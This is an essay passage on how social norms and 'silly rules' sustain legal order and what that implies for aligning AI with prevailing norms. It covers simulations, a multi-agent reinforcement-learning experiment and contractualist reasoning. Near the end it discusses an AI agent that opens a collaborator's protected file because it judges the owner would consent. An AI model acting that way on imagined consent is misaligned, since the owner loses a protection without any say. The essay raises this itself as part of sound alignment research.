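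A ruler with a police force depends less on volunteers to punish violations. Hadfield and Weingast wonder whether a community that shifts to central enforcement also shifts away from the rule of law, because the ruler no longer has to keep ordinary people's support. They suspect that no legal order can rely on official force alone. Doing so would be very expensive, partly because someone has to make the enforcers themselves obey. If they are right, this gives a large population some protection from a small group of rulers, but it doesn't protect a minority from a majority that is willing to enforce the rules against it.

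### Does the circle widen?

Gowder is more hopeful about excluded groups. A king might obey the law in dealing with the nobles because they control the soldiers, while merchants have no such protection. If the king then builds a central army, the nobles can no longer resist alone. They may need the merchants' help, and to get it they will have to support laws that protect merchants too. The law becomes more general if the two groups together are strong enough, but otherwise the result may be a dictatorship.

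Because such shocks happen from time to time, Gowder expects laws that serve broad groups to last longer on average than laws that serve narrow ones. He calls this long-run tendency towards more equal law a limited "teleology of equality". It doesn't require anyone to aim at equality, because less equal legal systems would break down more often.

He also argues that the most stable laws openly treat people as equals. Citizens will help uphold a legal system only if they think others will too, and a law that visibly disregards some of them gives everyone reason to doubt that others will. People may also reject a law that insults them even if they would be worse off without it. Gowder's examples include Malcolm X's rejection of the American legal system and the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which began after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a black man. Both are hard to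 explain by narrow self-interest.

Gowder says these conjectures go beyond the evidence in his book, and he names several exceptions. An unequal system may last for centuries if nothing tests it, which is too long to help someone born a slave in Athens. It may even survive some shocks better than an equal one, because an elite that gains enormously from the law will defend it more fiercely than a whole population that gains a little. Gowder describes the United States before the abolition of slavery, and to a lesser extent under the segregation laws that followed, as having "the rule of law for whites only". On his account, the rule of law helps people defend power they already have but doesn't give power to people who have none.

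The reviewer in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Blogging the ARPS* admires Hadfield and Weingast's work but thinks it explains legal order and not the rule of law. In England, ordinary courts once worked normally alongside the Star Chamber, which the reviewer treats as an instrument of lawless royal power. Those courts might have had every feature on Hadfield and Weingast's list, but the reviewer thinks a society has the rule of law only if officials exercise no power outside such a system. Above all, officials must be unable to imprison or punish people without a proper trial. The reviewer also thinks Hadfield and Weingast give too little weight to corruption.

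This seems right, and it helps explain why the theory can't protect Carla. A community can have fair procedures that satisfy everyone entitled to use them and still treat other people however it likes. As with the stable tyranny, only a separate moral premise can rule that out.

An Athenian citizen who lost a case had much the same reason to accept the verdict as Finnis's farmer has to obey the law, because the courts protected him too. A slave who received no such protection didn't have that reason, so the same court could have authority over a citizen but not over the people he owned.

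## What do arbitrary rules contribute to a system of norms?

Awá men in the Brazilian Amazon spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm in smoke unless they are storing them in the rafters. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

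The anthropologists Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal (2010), in *Ontology of the self and material culture*, described these habits after fieldwork between 2005 and 2009. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI system that has to learn arrow-making by watching the Awá. A system that looked for the purpose of each step might drop the steps that don't improve the arrow, such as smoking the feathers. Its arrows would fly perfectly well, but it would be breaking the group's rules. One Awá man already breaks them. His arrows are 2.3 metres long, while the other men's are between 1.4 and 1.7 metres, and he uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. (The ethnographers call his arrows "another sign" that he is losing his Awá identity, so the villagers may have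 had other reasons to avoid him.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule *important* if a person who follows it gives someone else a direct material benefit, and *silly* if not. Speed limits are important because they make other people safer. Dress codes are silly because breaking one may offend people but doesn't harm them materially. The black funeral clothes are silly, while the sashes are important because they protect drivers as well as mourners from accidents.

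Calling a rule arbitrary describes its material effects, not how much people care about it. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and fire with masculinity and divinity. Hernando and her co-authors concluded that neither usefulness nor symbolism alone explains why Awá men make arrows, and that making them is part of the men's sense of who they are.

Punishing harmless behaviour takes effort, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it gives a group information about who would enforce its norms. A miller who fears a boycott doesn't cheat, so neither of the two bakers, Anna and Ben, can easily tell whether the other would still join one. But suppose people in their village also disapprove of traders who work bareheaded. Anna can then see every market day whether Ben objects. If he does, she has some reason to think he would also object to bad flour.

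### A group that people can leave

The 2018 paper turns this idea into a model based on Hadfield and Weingast's. Each member of a group is either a punisher, who reacts to every breach, or a non-punisher, who reacts to none. Members never switch type. In each period:

1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group. Anyone who leaves gets 0 from then on.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs, and chance determines whether a silly or an important rule applies to each meeting.
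3. Punishers pay a small cost to signal that they would punish a breach, and everyone in the meeting sees the signal.
4. Chance makes one of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander.
5. An outsider, called a scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
6. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing either way.

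Members know the rules and the payoffs but not how many of the others are punishers, so they estimate the share from the people they meet. Leaving aside the signalling cost, membership is worth having if more than half of the others are punishers. Someone who leaves never has a reason to come back, because they learn nothing more about the group from outside.

The estimate works like a running count. A member with a long history in the group might start with the equivalent of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, which gives an estimate of 60%. Seeing one more non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or about 59%. A less confident member might also start at 60%, but with counts of only 1.2 and 0.8. A single non-punisher then lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and membership no longer seems worthwhile.

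Silly rules help the less confident member by letting them observe more people without risking a loss of 1 at any meeting. If the member meets six punishers and four non-punishers under silly rules, the estimate is again 60%, but one more non-punisher now lowers it only to about 55%.

Suppose signalling does not reduce anyone's payoff. Let *d* be the *density* of silly rules, the share of meetings in which a silly rule applies. If *d* is 0.9999 and a new member watches 100 meetings before deciding whether to leave or stay for good, the member can expect only 0.01 important meetings in that time. Watching therefore carries almost no risk, and 100 observations give a fairly good estimate of the share of punishers. As *d* approaches 1, the member can watch more meetings while facing fewer important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the member does as well as someone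 who knew the true share from the start.

The proof assumes that silly rules add meetings without replacing or delaying important ones. At a density of 0.9, members have ten meetings in the time a group without silly rules has one. The assumption is reasonable for a rule about hats, which people can enforce with a glance while they do something else, but less so for a rule that takes up four hours a day.

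It also matters that a punisher in the model punishes violations of every rule. If villagers were strict about hats and relaxed about fraud, Anna would learn nothing useful from Ben's remarks about hats, and might trust him when she shouldn't. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of human enforcement, notes that informal rules about how to punish violations vary substantially between societies, so how much one kind of enforcement reveals about another may vary too.

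### What happened in the simulations

Real signals take effort or resources, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members with different densities and signalling costs. They ran 1,000 groups for each setting and counted a group as surviving while at least two members remained. Each *timestep* was long enough for a member to expect one important meeting.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' starting beliefs | Effect of dense silly rules when signalling is cheap |
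| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, held firmly | No benefit, only cost |
| Shock to beliefs | 60% | 60%, held loosely | More groups survive |
| Real decline | 40% | 60%, held loosely | Groups collapse sooner |

Members of the stable group already know enough, so more information is worthless to them, but signalling still lowers their payoffs. With 60% punishers, a victim under an important rule averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Members are victims half the time, so membership is worth 0.1 per timestep before subtracting any loss from signalling. If signalling lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02 per meeting, a punisher loses 0.02 per timestep in a group without silly rules, but 0.2 when the density of silly rules is 0.9, which is twice what membership is worth. In the simulations with this signalling loss, the densest groups collapsed quickly, while the groups with the fewest silly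 rules kept their size.

The second simulation represents a false alarm. The share of punishers is still 60%, so everyone would do well to stay, but members have lost confidence in their estimate of it. After a few unlucky meetings, many of them may leave. When signalling was only a small burden, about 75% of groups with a density of 0.9 survived for 250 timesteps, with an average of about 50 members. Even the surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they settled down. The denser groups had a clear advantage, but they also lost half their members, who would have done better to stay.

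In the third simulation, the share of punishers really has fallen to 40%, and the average victim loses 0.2. With signalling at only 0.0005 per meeting, most of the groups dense with silly rules collapse after a few timesteps, while groups with fewer last considerably longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the quick collapse as a success, because members were losing by staying and could get 0 elsewhere. It would be much less of a success for people who would lose their home or family by leaving.

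When a group has many silly rules, its members can better judge whether the group still works, so fewer of them abandon a good group or stay in a bad one. This benefit disappears once everyone is sure whether the group works, so silly rules can be useful in the long run only if something keeps making people unsure, such as newcomers or a change in the environment.

### Poisonous berries and harmless ones

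Anna may believe that bad flour deserves a boycott and still be poor at organising one. Another possible benefit of silly rules is that they give people practice, which Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents were neural networks that used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error. The agents began with no knowledge of rules or punishment, and even had to learn how to move, using the coloured pixels they saw and the points they received.

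Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, gathered berries of 24 colours in a small two-dimensional world. Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, and then cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

Agents could also fire a beam at each other. Each hit took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In two of the three versions of the game, an agent that ate a forbidden berry appeared in a different colour to the other agents, though it couldn't see its own mark. An agent that hit a marked agent gained a net 15 points instead of losing 20, but the group as a whole still lost 20 points from each such punishment.

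| Version | Forbidden berries | Populations trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | None | 5 |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | 15 |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry | 15 |

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of rules they did, because punishment followed the mistake much sooner than the poison's effects did. Both sets of rules also eventually gave the group more points than having no rules, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment.

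Surprisingly, agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when a harmless one was forbidden too. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that groups with the extra taboo scored significantly more total points in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The advantage in total points didn't last to the end of training, though the agents with two taboos continued to spend less time poisoned.

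The order in which the agents learned helps explain this. They first stopped shooting at innocent agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then learned to leave forbidden berries alone. An agent can't learn to avoid punishment until others can deliver it. Avoiding a berry requires knowing that particular berry, but chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever that agent has eaten. A second taboo therefore gives agents more offenders to practise on early in training, which helps them enforce the rule that matters.

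Köster and colleagues also tested trained agents one at a time in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. In the full game, populations that punished more in the early stages spent less time poisoned later. This correlation was strong among populations with only the important rule (−0.79) but weaker among those with the silly rule (−0.39), where it could easily have arisen by chance.

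A 2020 version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, also reports that some populations with one taboo resumed shooting innocent agents after learning not to, while none with two taboos did. The experimenters also varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The extra taboo tended to help more in crowded worlds and when the poison was harder to identify, but the pattern was uneven. Of the group sizes tested, the benefit was greatest with eight players, the number used in the main experiment, so the main result may overstate how much the extra taboo helps in general.

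The experiment shows that the benefits of extra practice can outweigh its drawbacks, but not that the practice has to come from a silly rule. A second useful rule, such as one against another poisonous berry, should provide just as much practice and also prevent harm, but the experiment didn't test one. The skill was also unusually easy to transfer because the marks made every offender look the same to the other agents. A person who can spot a bare head across the street, by contrast, may be bad at spotting an underweight sack of flour.

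The practice benefit is temporary, like the information benefit in the earlier model. Skilled punishers gain little from more practice, but any society has children who still need to learn. This might explain why adults keep correcting table manners, although a simulation with a fixed population of twelve can't test this.

### Why are there so many silly rules?

Both studies show ways that silly rules could help a group, but groups may have them for other reasons. Köster and colleagues supplied the taboos and a generous reward for punishing, so their experiment can't explain where either comes from. They say that higher payoffs in a simulation don't prove that silly rules evolved because of those payoffs.

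*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests a rival explanation, that norms without material consequences can signal allegiance to a group and a willingness to follow its norms in general. Silly rules may instead survive by accident. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that the ways norms arise and persist put few limits on their content, so they need not be fair or efficient. If people can come to punish almost anything, we should expect many rules that help nobody.

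People may also keep pointless rules because they can't tell them from useful ones. In some Latin American communities, cooks add ash to maize when they prepare it. Most can give no reason except tradition. But the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can cause dementia and death. A cook who dropped every custom that seemed to have no purpose would drop this one too.

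These explanations are compatible with each other and with the two models. The models show that a rule with no merits of its own may still be part of a system that benefits people. This gives some support to the coordination view, but for having plenty of such rules rather than for any particular one. Suppose a group has ten important rules and ninety silly ones, all equally likely to come up. If it repeals one silly rule, its members will have 9.9 meetings for each one that involves an important rule, instead of ten. They lose 1% of their observations, which is too little to justify a particular dress code.

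How the rule disappears might matter more. If the group openly repeals it, everyone knows there is nothing left to punish. But if people simply stop punishing breaches, others may conclude that the important rules have lost their support too. The model can't show how serious this danger is, because it assumes that the rules never change and that everyone knows them.

### The people who have to obey

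Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give failing to wear a head covering in public as an example of a harmless breach. They class the rule as silly because breaking it leaves nobody else materially worse off. This definition ignores the burden on the person who has to obey, so it gives the same label to a rule about which hand to eat with. A woman who must cover her head whenever she goes outside may find this anything from a comfort to a humiliation, and the penalties for refusing may be severe.

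By the 2018 definition, the taboo against eating the poisonous berry would be a silly rule, because eating it harms only the eater. Köster and colleagues call the taboo important because they ask whether a rule directly affects anyone's welfare, including that of the person who obeys it. Their definition is better, and it also makes a dress code that worsens women's lives an important rule with a bad effect, rather than a silly one.

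The simulations share the omission, because the people who obey or break the rules are outsiders, and the simulations don't count their payoffs. The only loss they count from a silly rule is what punishers give up to signal. Suppose instead that members had to obey the rules themselves, and that signalling did not reduce anyone's payoff. Suppose also that 60% of members are punishers and the density of silly rules is 0.9. Membership is worth 0.1 per timestep, and each timestep includes nine meetings under silly rules. If the silly rules bind only women, and obeying reduces a woman's payoff by 0.02 each time, she loses 0.18 per timestep. She would be better off leaving, while the men would still gain the full 0.1.

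If the women can leave, the group will shrink and its members will learn that the rules are too burdensome, but if they can't, the group will keep its members and look robust. The number of people who stay is a fair measure of a group's value only when they are free to leave. The women are in much the same position as Carla, the baker whose help nobody needs, because the rules can last without serving their interests.

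None of this refutes the claim that silly rules can help a group when they are easy to follow. It gives the group a reason to choose such rules, since it learns no more from a burdensome rule than from a trivial one. The Awá are an awkward example because four hours of work a day is a large burden. If their arrow-making rules are worth that work, the reason is more likely to be what arrows mean to the men than what the group learns about enforcement.

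### Two mistakes an AI system could make

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two errors that an AI system is likely to make if it can't tell silly rules from important ones. The first is misjudging which rules will hold in an unfamiliar place. Suppose a system has learned its norms in a town where people wear black to funerals and drive slowly past schools. If it treats both rules as equally likely to hold elsewhere, it will be too confident about the black clothes and not confident enough about the slow driving. Silly rules can vary between communities for no reason, but important rules meet needs that most communities share, so they should vary only for a reason.

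Conventions are an exception to this useful rule of thumb. Keeping left is an important rule because it protects other drivers, yet drivers in many countries keep right only because others do. An AI system should expect nearly every country to have a rule about which side to drive on, but it should not assume which side. It therefore needs to distinguish a rule's function from the arbitrary details of how the rule serves it.

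The second error is to treat every enforced rule as equally important. This does no harm while the system can follow them all. But suppose a care robot works in a home where everyone must clean their shoes or wheels at the door, and it sees through the window that the owner has collapsed. If it gives cleanliness and the owner's safety equal weight, it may stop to wipe its wheels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a system under pressure should put the important rules first and compromise on the silly ones.

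Some language models have trouble with an even simpler version of this choice. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, put a model into a group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated rule, such as including a certain symbol. Some members also had habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer often copied the habits along with the rule. The experimenters then limited its answers to 200 words and gave the others habits that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The sensible response was to drop the sonnet and keep the symbol, but most of the models tested went on copying and did much worse both at the task and at following the rule. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when they lose something by copying.

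That experiment tested whether models can tell a rule from a habit. Telling a silly rule from an important one is harder, because people enforce both. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by, and points out that people punish breaches of such rules just as seriously as breaches that cause harm. The severity of a punishment is therefore a poor guide to whether the rule protects anyone.

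Even a system that could identify silly rules perfectly would need to be careful about sacrificing them. An AI system that runs a hospital kitchen might find one evening that it has only pork left. A Muslim patient's refusal to eat pork gives nobody else a material benefit, so the rule is silly by the 2018 definition. But most such patients would much rather go hungry until morning than discover they had eaten pork. A rule's importance to the people who live by it is therefore a reason to give it priority, just as its material benefit is.

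A silly rule can also become harmful. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* recounts an example Gillian Hadfield gave in a talk in September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A year earlier, anyone who wore a mask in the street would have been breaking an unwritten rule about how people dress. By the time of the talk, wearing a mask protected other people from a dangerous disease. A system that had learned the old rule and correctly classified it as silly would have needed to notice the change.

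## Why would anyone make prevailing norms the standard for AI behaviour?

An AI system that helps people write comedy may offer a mildly offensive joke. The same joke would be out of place from a company's technical support assistant, even if both ran on the same underlying model, because people in the two settings expect and tolerate different things. Joel Leibo and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, think we should judge all AI behaviour this way. In their view, a system behaves well if it behaves appropriately for its setting, and the people in that setting determine what is appropriate.

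*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* sets out a theory of norms, and a separate paper by the same researchers, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, develops it further. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) draw the lessons for AI in *Societal and technological progress*, where the views are their own and not their employer's. Together these papers probably make the strongest case for taking prevailing norms as the standard.

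### What counts as a norm

On this theory, people mostly act by answering a question like "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They fill in the answer from memory and habit, much as a language model continues a text, without working out which action would have the best outcome.

A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Suppose someone could edit a driver's memory so that everyone who had kept left now seemed to have kept right. If that would make the driver more likely to keep right, the driver is sensitive to convention. Lewis's drivers kept left because each wanted to match the others, but a convention in this sense doesn't require any particular motive. The definition therefore includes habits that solve no coordination problem, such as a family's way of celebrating birthdays.

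A *sanction* is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. Sanctions work partly by influencing bystanders. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, your friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister will never hear of it and so isn't punished.

The authors call a behaviour *normative* if a large group of people, mostly strangers, have a convention of approving of it or of disapproving of the alternative. People copy how others scold just as they copy how others drive. This is close to the idea of a prevailing norm because it depends on what people enforce, regardless of its merit.

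The 2026 paper conjectures that populations with such norms will tend to keep them and that newcomers will adopt them. Each act of disapproval sets a precedent for the next, and newcomers learn by watching what people disapprove of. Norms can change quickly if enough people shift together, as happened with smoking in public, but a person acting alone can rarely change a norm among strangers. If the conjectures are right, they apply to cruel norms as well as kind ones. The 2024 paper concedes that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour.

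The definition also allows norms to conflict, because one established pattern of approval is enough to make a behaviour normative. If half a city scolds shopkeepers for opening on Sundays and the other half scolds them for closing, both opening and closing are normative. An instruction to follow the prevailing norm would not determine what an AI system should do there.

### Living together without agreeing

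According to Leibo and colleagues, much work on AI alignment assumes that people's moral disagreements are mistakes. They call the underlying idea the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*. It holds that rational agents would all arrive at one correct set of beliefs, values or plans if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. They associate it with the online community LessWrong. Their main example is *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

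They don't claim to refute the axiom, which they compare to Euclid's parallel postulate. Geometers can replace that postulate and still get a consistent geometry. Flat geometry suits a tabletop but not the surface of a globe. Similarly, they think a theory that treats disagreement as permanent will be more useful for AI than one that treats it as temporary. They ask "How can we live together?" rather than how to align AI with human values. Their answer is that societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, even though their members never come to share the same aims. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt.

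They propose four principles for designing AI systems to fit such a society:

1. *Contextual grounding.* A system needs information about where it is, whom it is dealing with and what is going on. If its designers don't know whether people will use it in a quiet library or a noisy casino, they have to make it bland enough for the library.
2. *Community customization.* Communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
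3. *Continual adaptation.* Systems keep learning from people's approval and disapproval after their release, because norms keep changing.
4. *Polycentric governance.* Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some of what counts as appropriate, and nobody decides everything.

A drawback of the first principle is that knowing the context often means collecting personal data. Leibo and colleagues suggest protections such as keeping some of that data on the user's own device. The second principle raises the harder problem of deciding how much a community's norms should count, which those norms can't determine themselves. Leibo and colleagues allow one company to supply a base model with fundamental safety limits and other developers to adapt the model for particular communities, but someone still has to choose those limits.

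### Three reasons to start from existing norms

The papers give several reasons for building AI around the norms people already have. The three that matter most here support different conclusions.

One reason is that people still disagree about questions such as whether human beings have souls, and whether a fair share is an equal one or depends on need or effort. Leibo and colleagues say that more education, information and time to think don't make such disagreements go away. Someone who believes that people would converge under ideal conditions can accept this, because nobody has ever been in those conditions. But even if people would never agree under ideal conditions, it doesn't follow that an AI system should go by the norms they have now. It could instead follow rules designed for people who disagree, such as leaving each person free to choose. People also disagree about norms themselves,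 and in Bicchieri's cases of pluralistic ignorance, a norm prevails even though few people agree with it.

A different argument is that imposing one morality on everyone provokes conflict. If AI systems keep acting in ways people find offensive or alien, the public may stop trusting them and governments may respond with bad regulation. Leibo and colleagues think this would make it harder to develop powerful AI carefully. Even preventing human extinction, a goal nearly everyone shares, requires agreement on which sacrifices are acceptable and who should make them. A safety plan that ignores disagreement about these sacrifices may never attract enough support to start, or may fail later because some countries or companies leave the work to others.

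This argument is persuasive for a single company whose model answers questions all over the world. It is less persuasive as a general defence of prevailing norms, because ending a bad norm can provoke conflict too. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, and the federal government had to enforce desegregation against fierce local resistance. Segregation was the prevailing norm in much of the South, and leaving it alone would have avoided a lot of conflict at the time. It might have led to worse conflict later, but the case for desegregation didn't depend on that. Any policy of avoiding conflict is also biased towards the people most able to cause trouble.

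The remaining argument is that people can't tell which of their own rules are essential. They punish breaches of silly and important rules in much the same way, so the rules look alike from inside a culture. The 2026 paper gives the example of bow-making among the Hadza of Tanzania, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Expert makers follow a complex traditional procedure, but researchers found that they didn't know about some of the trade-offs in designing a bow, and most justified their choices with comments such as "it is the Hadza way". Like the cooks who add ash to maize, they may be following useful steps that they can't explain.

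If you don't know which rules hold a society together, you have a good reason not to scrap many of them at once. But this is only a reason for caution, and it gets weaker as people learn what a rule does. The researchers who questioned the bow makers evidently understood trade-offs that the makers didn't. People who can't tell whether a rule is useful also can't be sure that it is harmless. And the people a rule burdens may know a good deal about it. A woman who can't leave the house without a head covering can know what the rule does to her without having a theory of social order.

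### From keeping the peace to being legitimate

If all three arguments succeed, a developer has good practical reasons to build systems that fit in with the people around them, and to be wary of overriding local rules. But none of the arguments shows that those rules are legitimate.

Leibo and colleagues list four things that can make a social arrangement stable. People may think it legitimate, as when someone accepts an unfavourable ruling because the judge followed a valid process. The state may coerce them, as it did to enforce desegregation. Powerful people may uphold the arrangement because they benefit from it. Or everyone may carry on as before. Only the first involves legitimacy, and only in the sociological sense, so we can infer very little from peace alone about whether anyone has the right to rule.

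Even together, these arguments don't show that prevailing norms are legitimate, because each is about what will happen if people try to change or override them. As with the stable tyranny, a conclusion about legitimacy needs a separate moral premise. The most promising one is that no company is entitled to decide for everyone else how to live. Much of the patchwork view's appeal seems to come from this premise, and the 2024 paper comes close to stating it by raising the concern that aiming for alignment may inevitably mean that one group imposes its values on others. The premise is a good reason for developers to be modest, but it counts equally against domination within a community. If it is wrong for a company in California to impose its values on a village, it is also wrong for the village's elders to impose theirs on villagers who never accepted them and can't leave.

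### Is this relativism?

Leibo and colleagues reject a universal morality but deny that this makes them relativists, who treat each community's morality as beyond criticism. They argue that people with different values can live together only if they share some procedures for handling disputes, and that many of these people also condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. These norms have a history and may not be timeless truths, but liberal democracies have a practical reason to defend them because they protect pluralism.

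The answer works well against a group that tries to silence or destroy its rivals. It does less for people whose mistreatment doesn't disturb the peace. A community in which families kill "dishonoured" daughters may get on well with its neighbours and settle disputes with them in court. Several LessWrong members found the patchwork view attractive or useful, but one of them also thought some practices are atrocities whatever a community says, and that people should oppose them instead of compromising. Leibo and his co-authors could oppose the killings by appealing to the norms of the wider society, which forbid them. But that protects the daughters only as long as the wider society happens to have the right norm.

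Other members of the community thought the paper criticised the wrong view. They said that many alignment researchers don't believe in an objective morality for AI to discover, and accept that people can have different values without anyone being mistaken. According to them, these researchers worry mainly that nobody knows how to make a powerful system reliably pursue any intended goal, even a minimal one such as not killing everyone. One of them added that coherent extrapolated volition applies only where people's values already cohere, so it doesn't force agreement on anyone.

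The authors replied that someone still has to find out where values cohere. That person belongs to some culture and can't easily tell which of their values other cultures share. To an outsider, the result may look just like an imposition. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to put the proposal into practice, but it also applies to the authors' own approach, because someone has to decide which community a user belongs to and which of its members speak for it.

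The objection about powerful systems is harder to answer. Norms among people depend on approval and disapproval, so a system that could ignore or manipulate people's reactions might have no reason to follow those norms. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend spreading power among many institutions, with monitoring and sanctions strong enough to stop any person, company or AI system from dominating the rest. That is a sensible goal, and it would be useful even if researchers solved alignment. But it leaves open how people could sanction a system much more capable than they are, so it can't replace the work of making such a system safe.

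### What people could agree to

Contractualists also start from the fact that people disagree, but they look for principles that the people affected could agree to. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) propose that people negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, while an assistant should avoid harmful language.

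In practice this resembles the patchwork view. Different systems follow different norms, and nobody has to rank every possible outcome on a single scale. Learning a limited set of norms also takes fewer resources than learning the preferences of everyone a system might affect. But the two views differ on what gives a norm its force. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it comes from fair and impartial agreement, and a norm can prevail without that. They warn that many social norms are oppressive and can shape people's preferences in ways that go against their interests. Asking the majority isn't a safe remedy, because if most of the people who rate a model's answers don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, the model will learn not to detect them.

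Negotiation is slow and expensive, so contractualists also appeal to agreements that people would make if they did negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests one mathematical standard for these agreements, the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the arrangement with the largest *product* of everyone's gains, where a person's gain is what they get under the arrangement minus what they would have without it.

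Suppose two neighbours can share a benefit worth 100. If neither gets anything without a deal, the best split is 50 each, because 50 × 50 = 2,500 is the largest possible product of their shares. Now suppose one would get 40 without a deal and the other would still get nothing.

| Split | Gain of the neighbour with 40 | Gain of the neighbour with 0 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
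| 60 and 40 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| 70 and 30 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| 80 and 20 | 40 | 20 | 800 |

The neighbour who needs the deal less now gets 70. Agreement can therefore reproduce the inequalities people bring to it, much as the flour buyers' common logic could ignore Carla because the others didn't need her help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two ways to prevent this. One is to require that people bargain from a fair starting position. The other, which they favour, follows the contractualists John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon and requires that the standards be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Both approaches rely on a moral premise about fairness, but contractualists state theirs openly.

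Levine and colleagues treat ordinary rules as stored agreements. Working out what everyone would accept takes time and computing power, so an AI system should usually follow the rule, and reconsider it when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" may allow an ordinary car carrying a doctor to an emergency, but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. If a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and has agreed to it, a system that understood the purpose of the ban would make an exception.

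The party example doesn't really distinguish the two approaches, though, because if no neighbour minds, none will complain, and the patchwork view may also count the noise as appropriate that night. The approaches differ when people object but can't make their objections felt, because a prevailing norm reflects the reactions of those who can enforce it, while a contractualist has to consider everyone it affects.

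Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can reason in this way. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In half the cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved, including the person it normally protects. They gave four models different instructions:

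| Instruction | Easy cases | Hard cases | Length of the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the relevant rule and apply it | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| First choose between these two methods | Nearly perfect | Usually accurate | In between |

A fourth instruction was simply to make a decision. It produced very short answers, which were less accurate on the hard cases. Choosing a method first helped most with the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

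The experiment shows that models can save effort by reserving simulated negotiation for difficult cases. It doesn't show that real people would accept the results, since nobody asked the owners of any files. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on the agreement they thought ideal bargainers would reach, so models unsurprisingly did best when told to imagine such bargaining.

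The protected file example also shows the main risk of relying on imagined agreement. An agent that opens the file because it has concluded that the owner would consent may be right. But if the agent is wrong, the owner has lost a protection without having any say, and the agent can always claim that its simulation predicted consent. A prevailing norm against opening other people's files is easier to check, because people can observe what others do and what they object to. This is an advantage of the patchwork view, and contractualists could accept it by requiring agents to ask for actual consent whenever a mistake would be serious.

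Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, emphasise fair processes for choosing principles. They criticise the popular formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because it gives too little guidance when a system affects several people in different ways. They also think it offers the wrong kind of justification, because it gives too little weight to the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. The same criticism applies to a norm whose only defence is that most people follow it.

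### Principles that developers write

Most people who use an AI system have not negotiated anything with its developer. Companies write the principles themselves and train their models to follow them. Levine and colleagues describe one method, Constitutional AI, in which the model answers a request, criticises its answer in light of a written constitution and revises it. The developer trains the model on the revised answers, has it produce new ones, and then trains it further using judgements of how well those follow the constitution.

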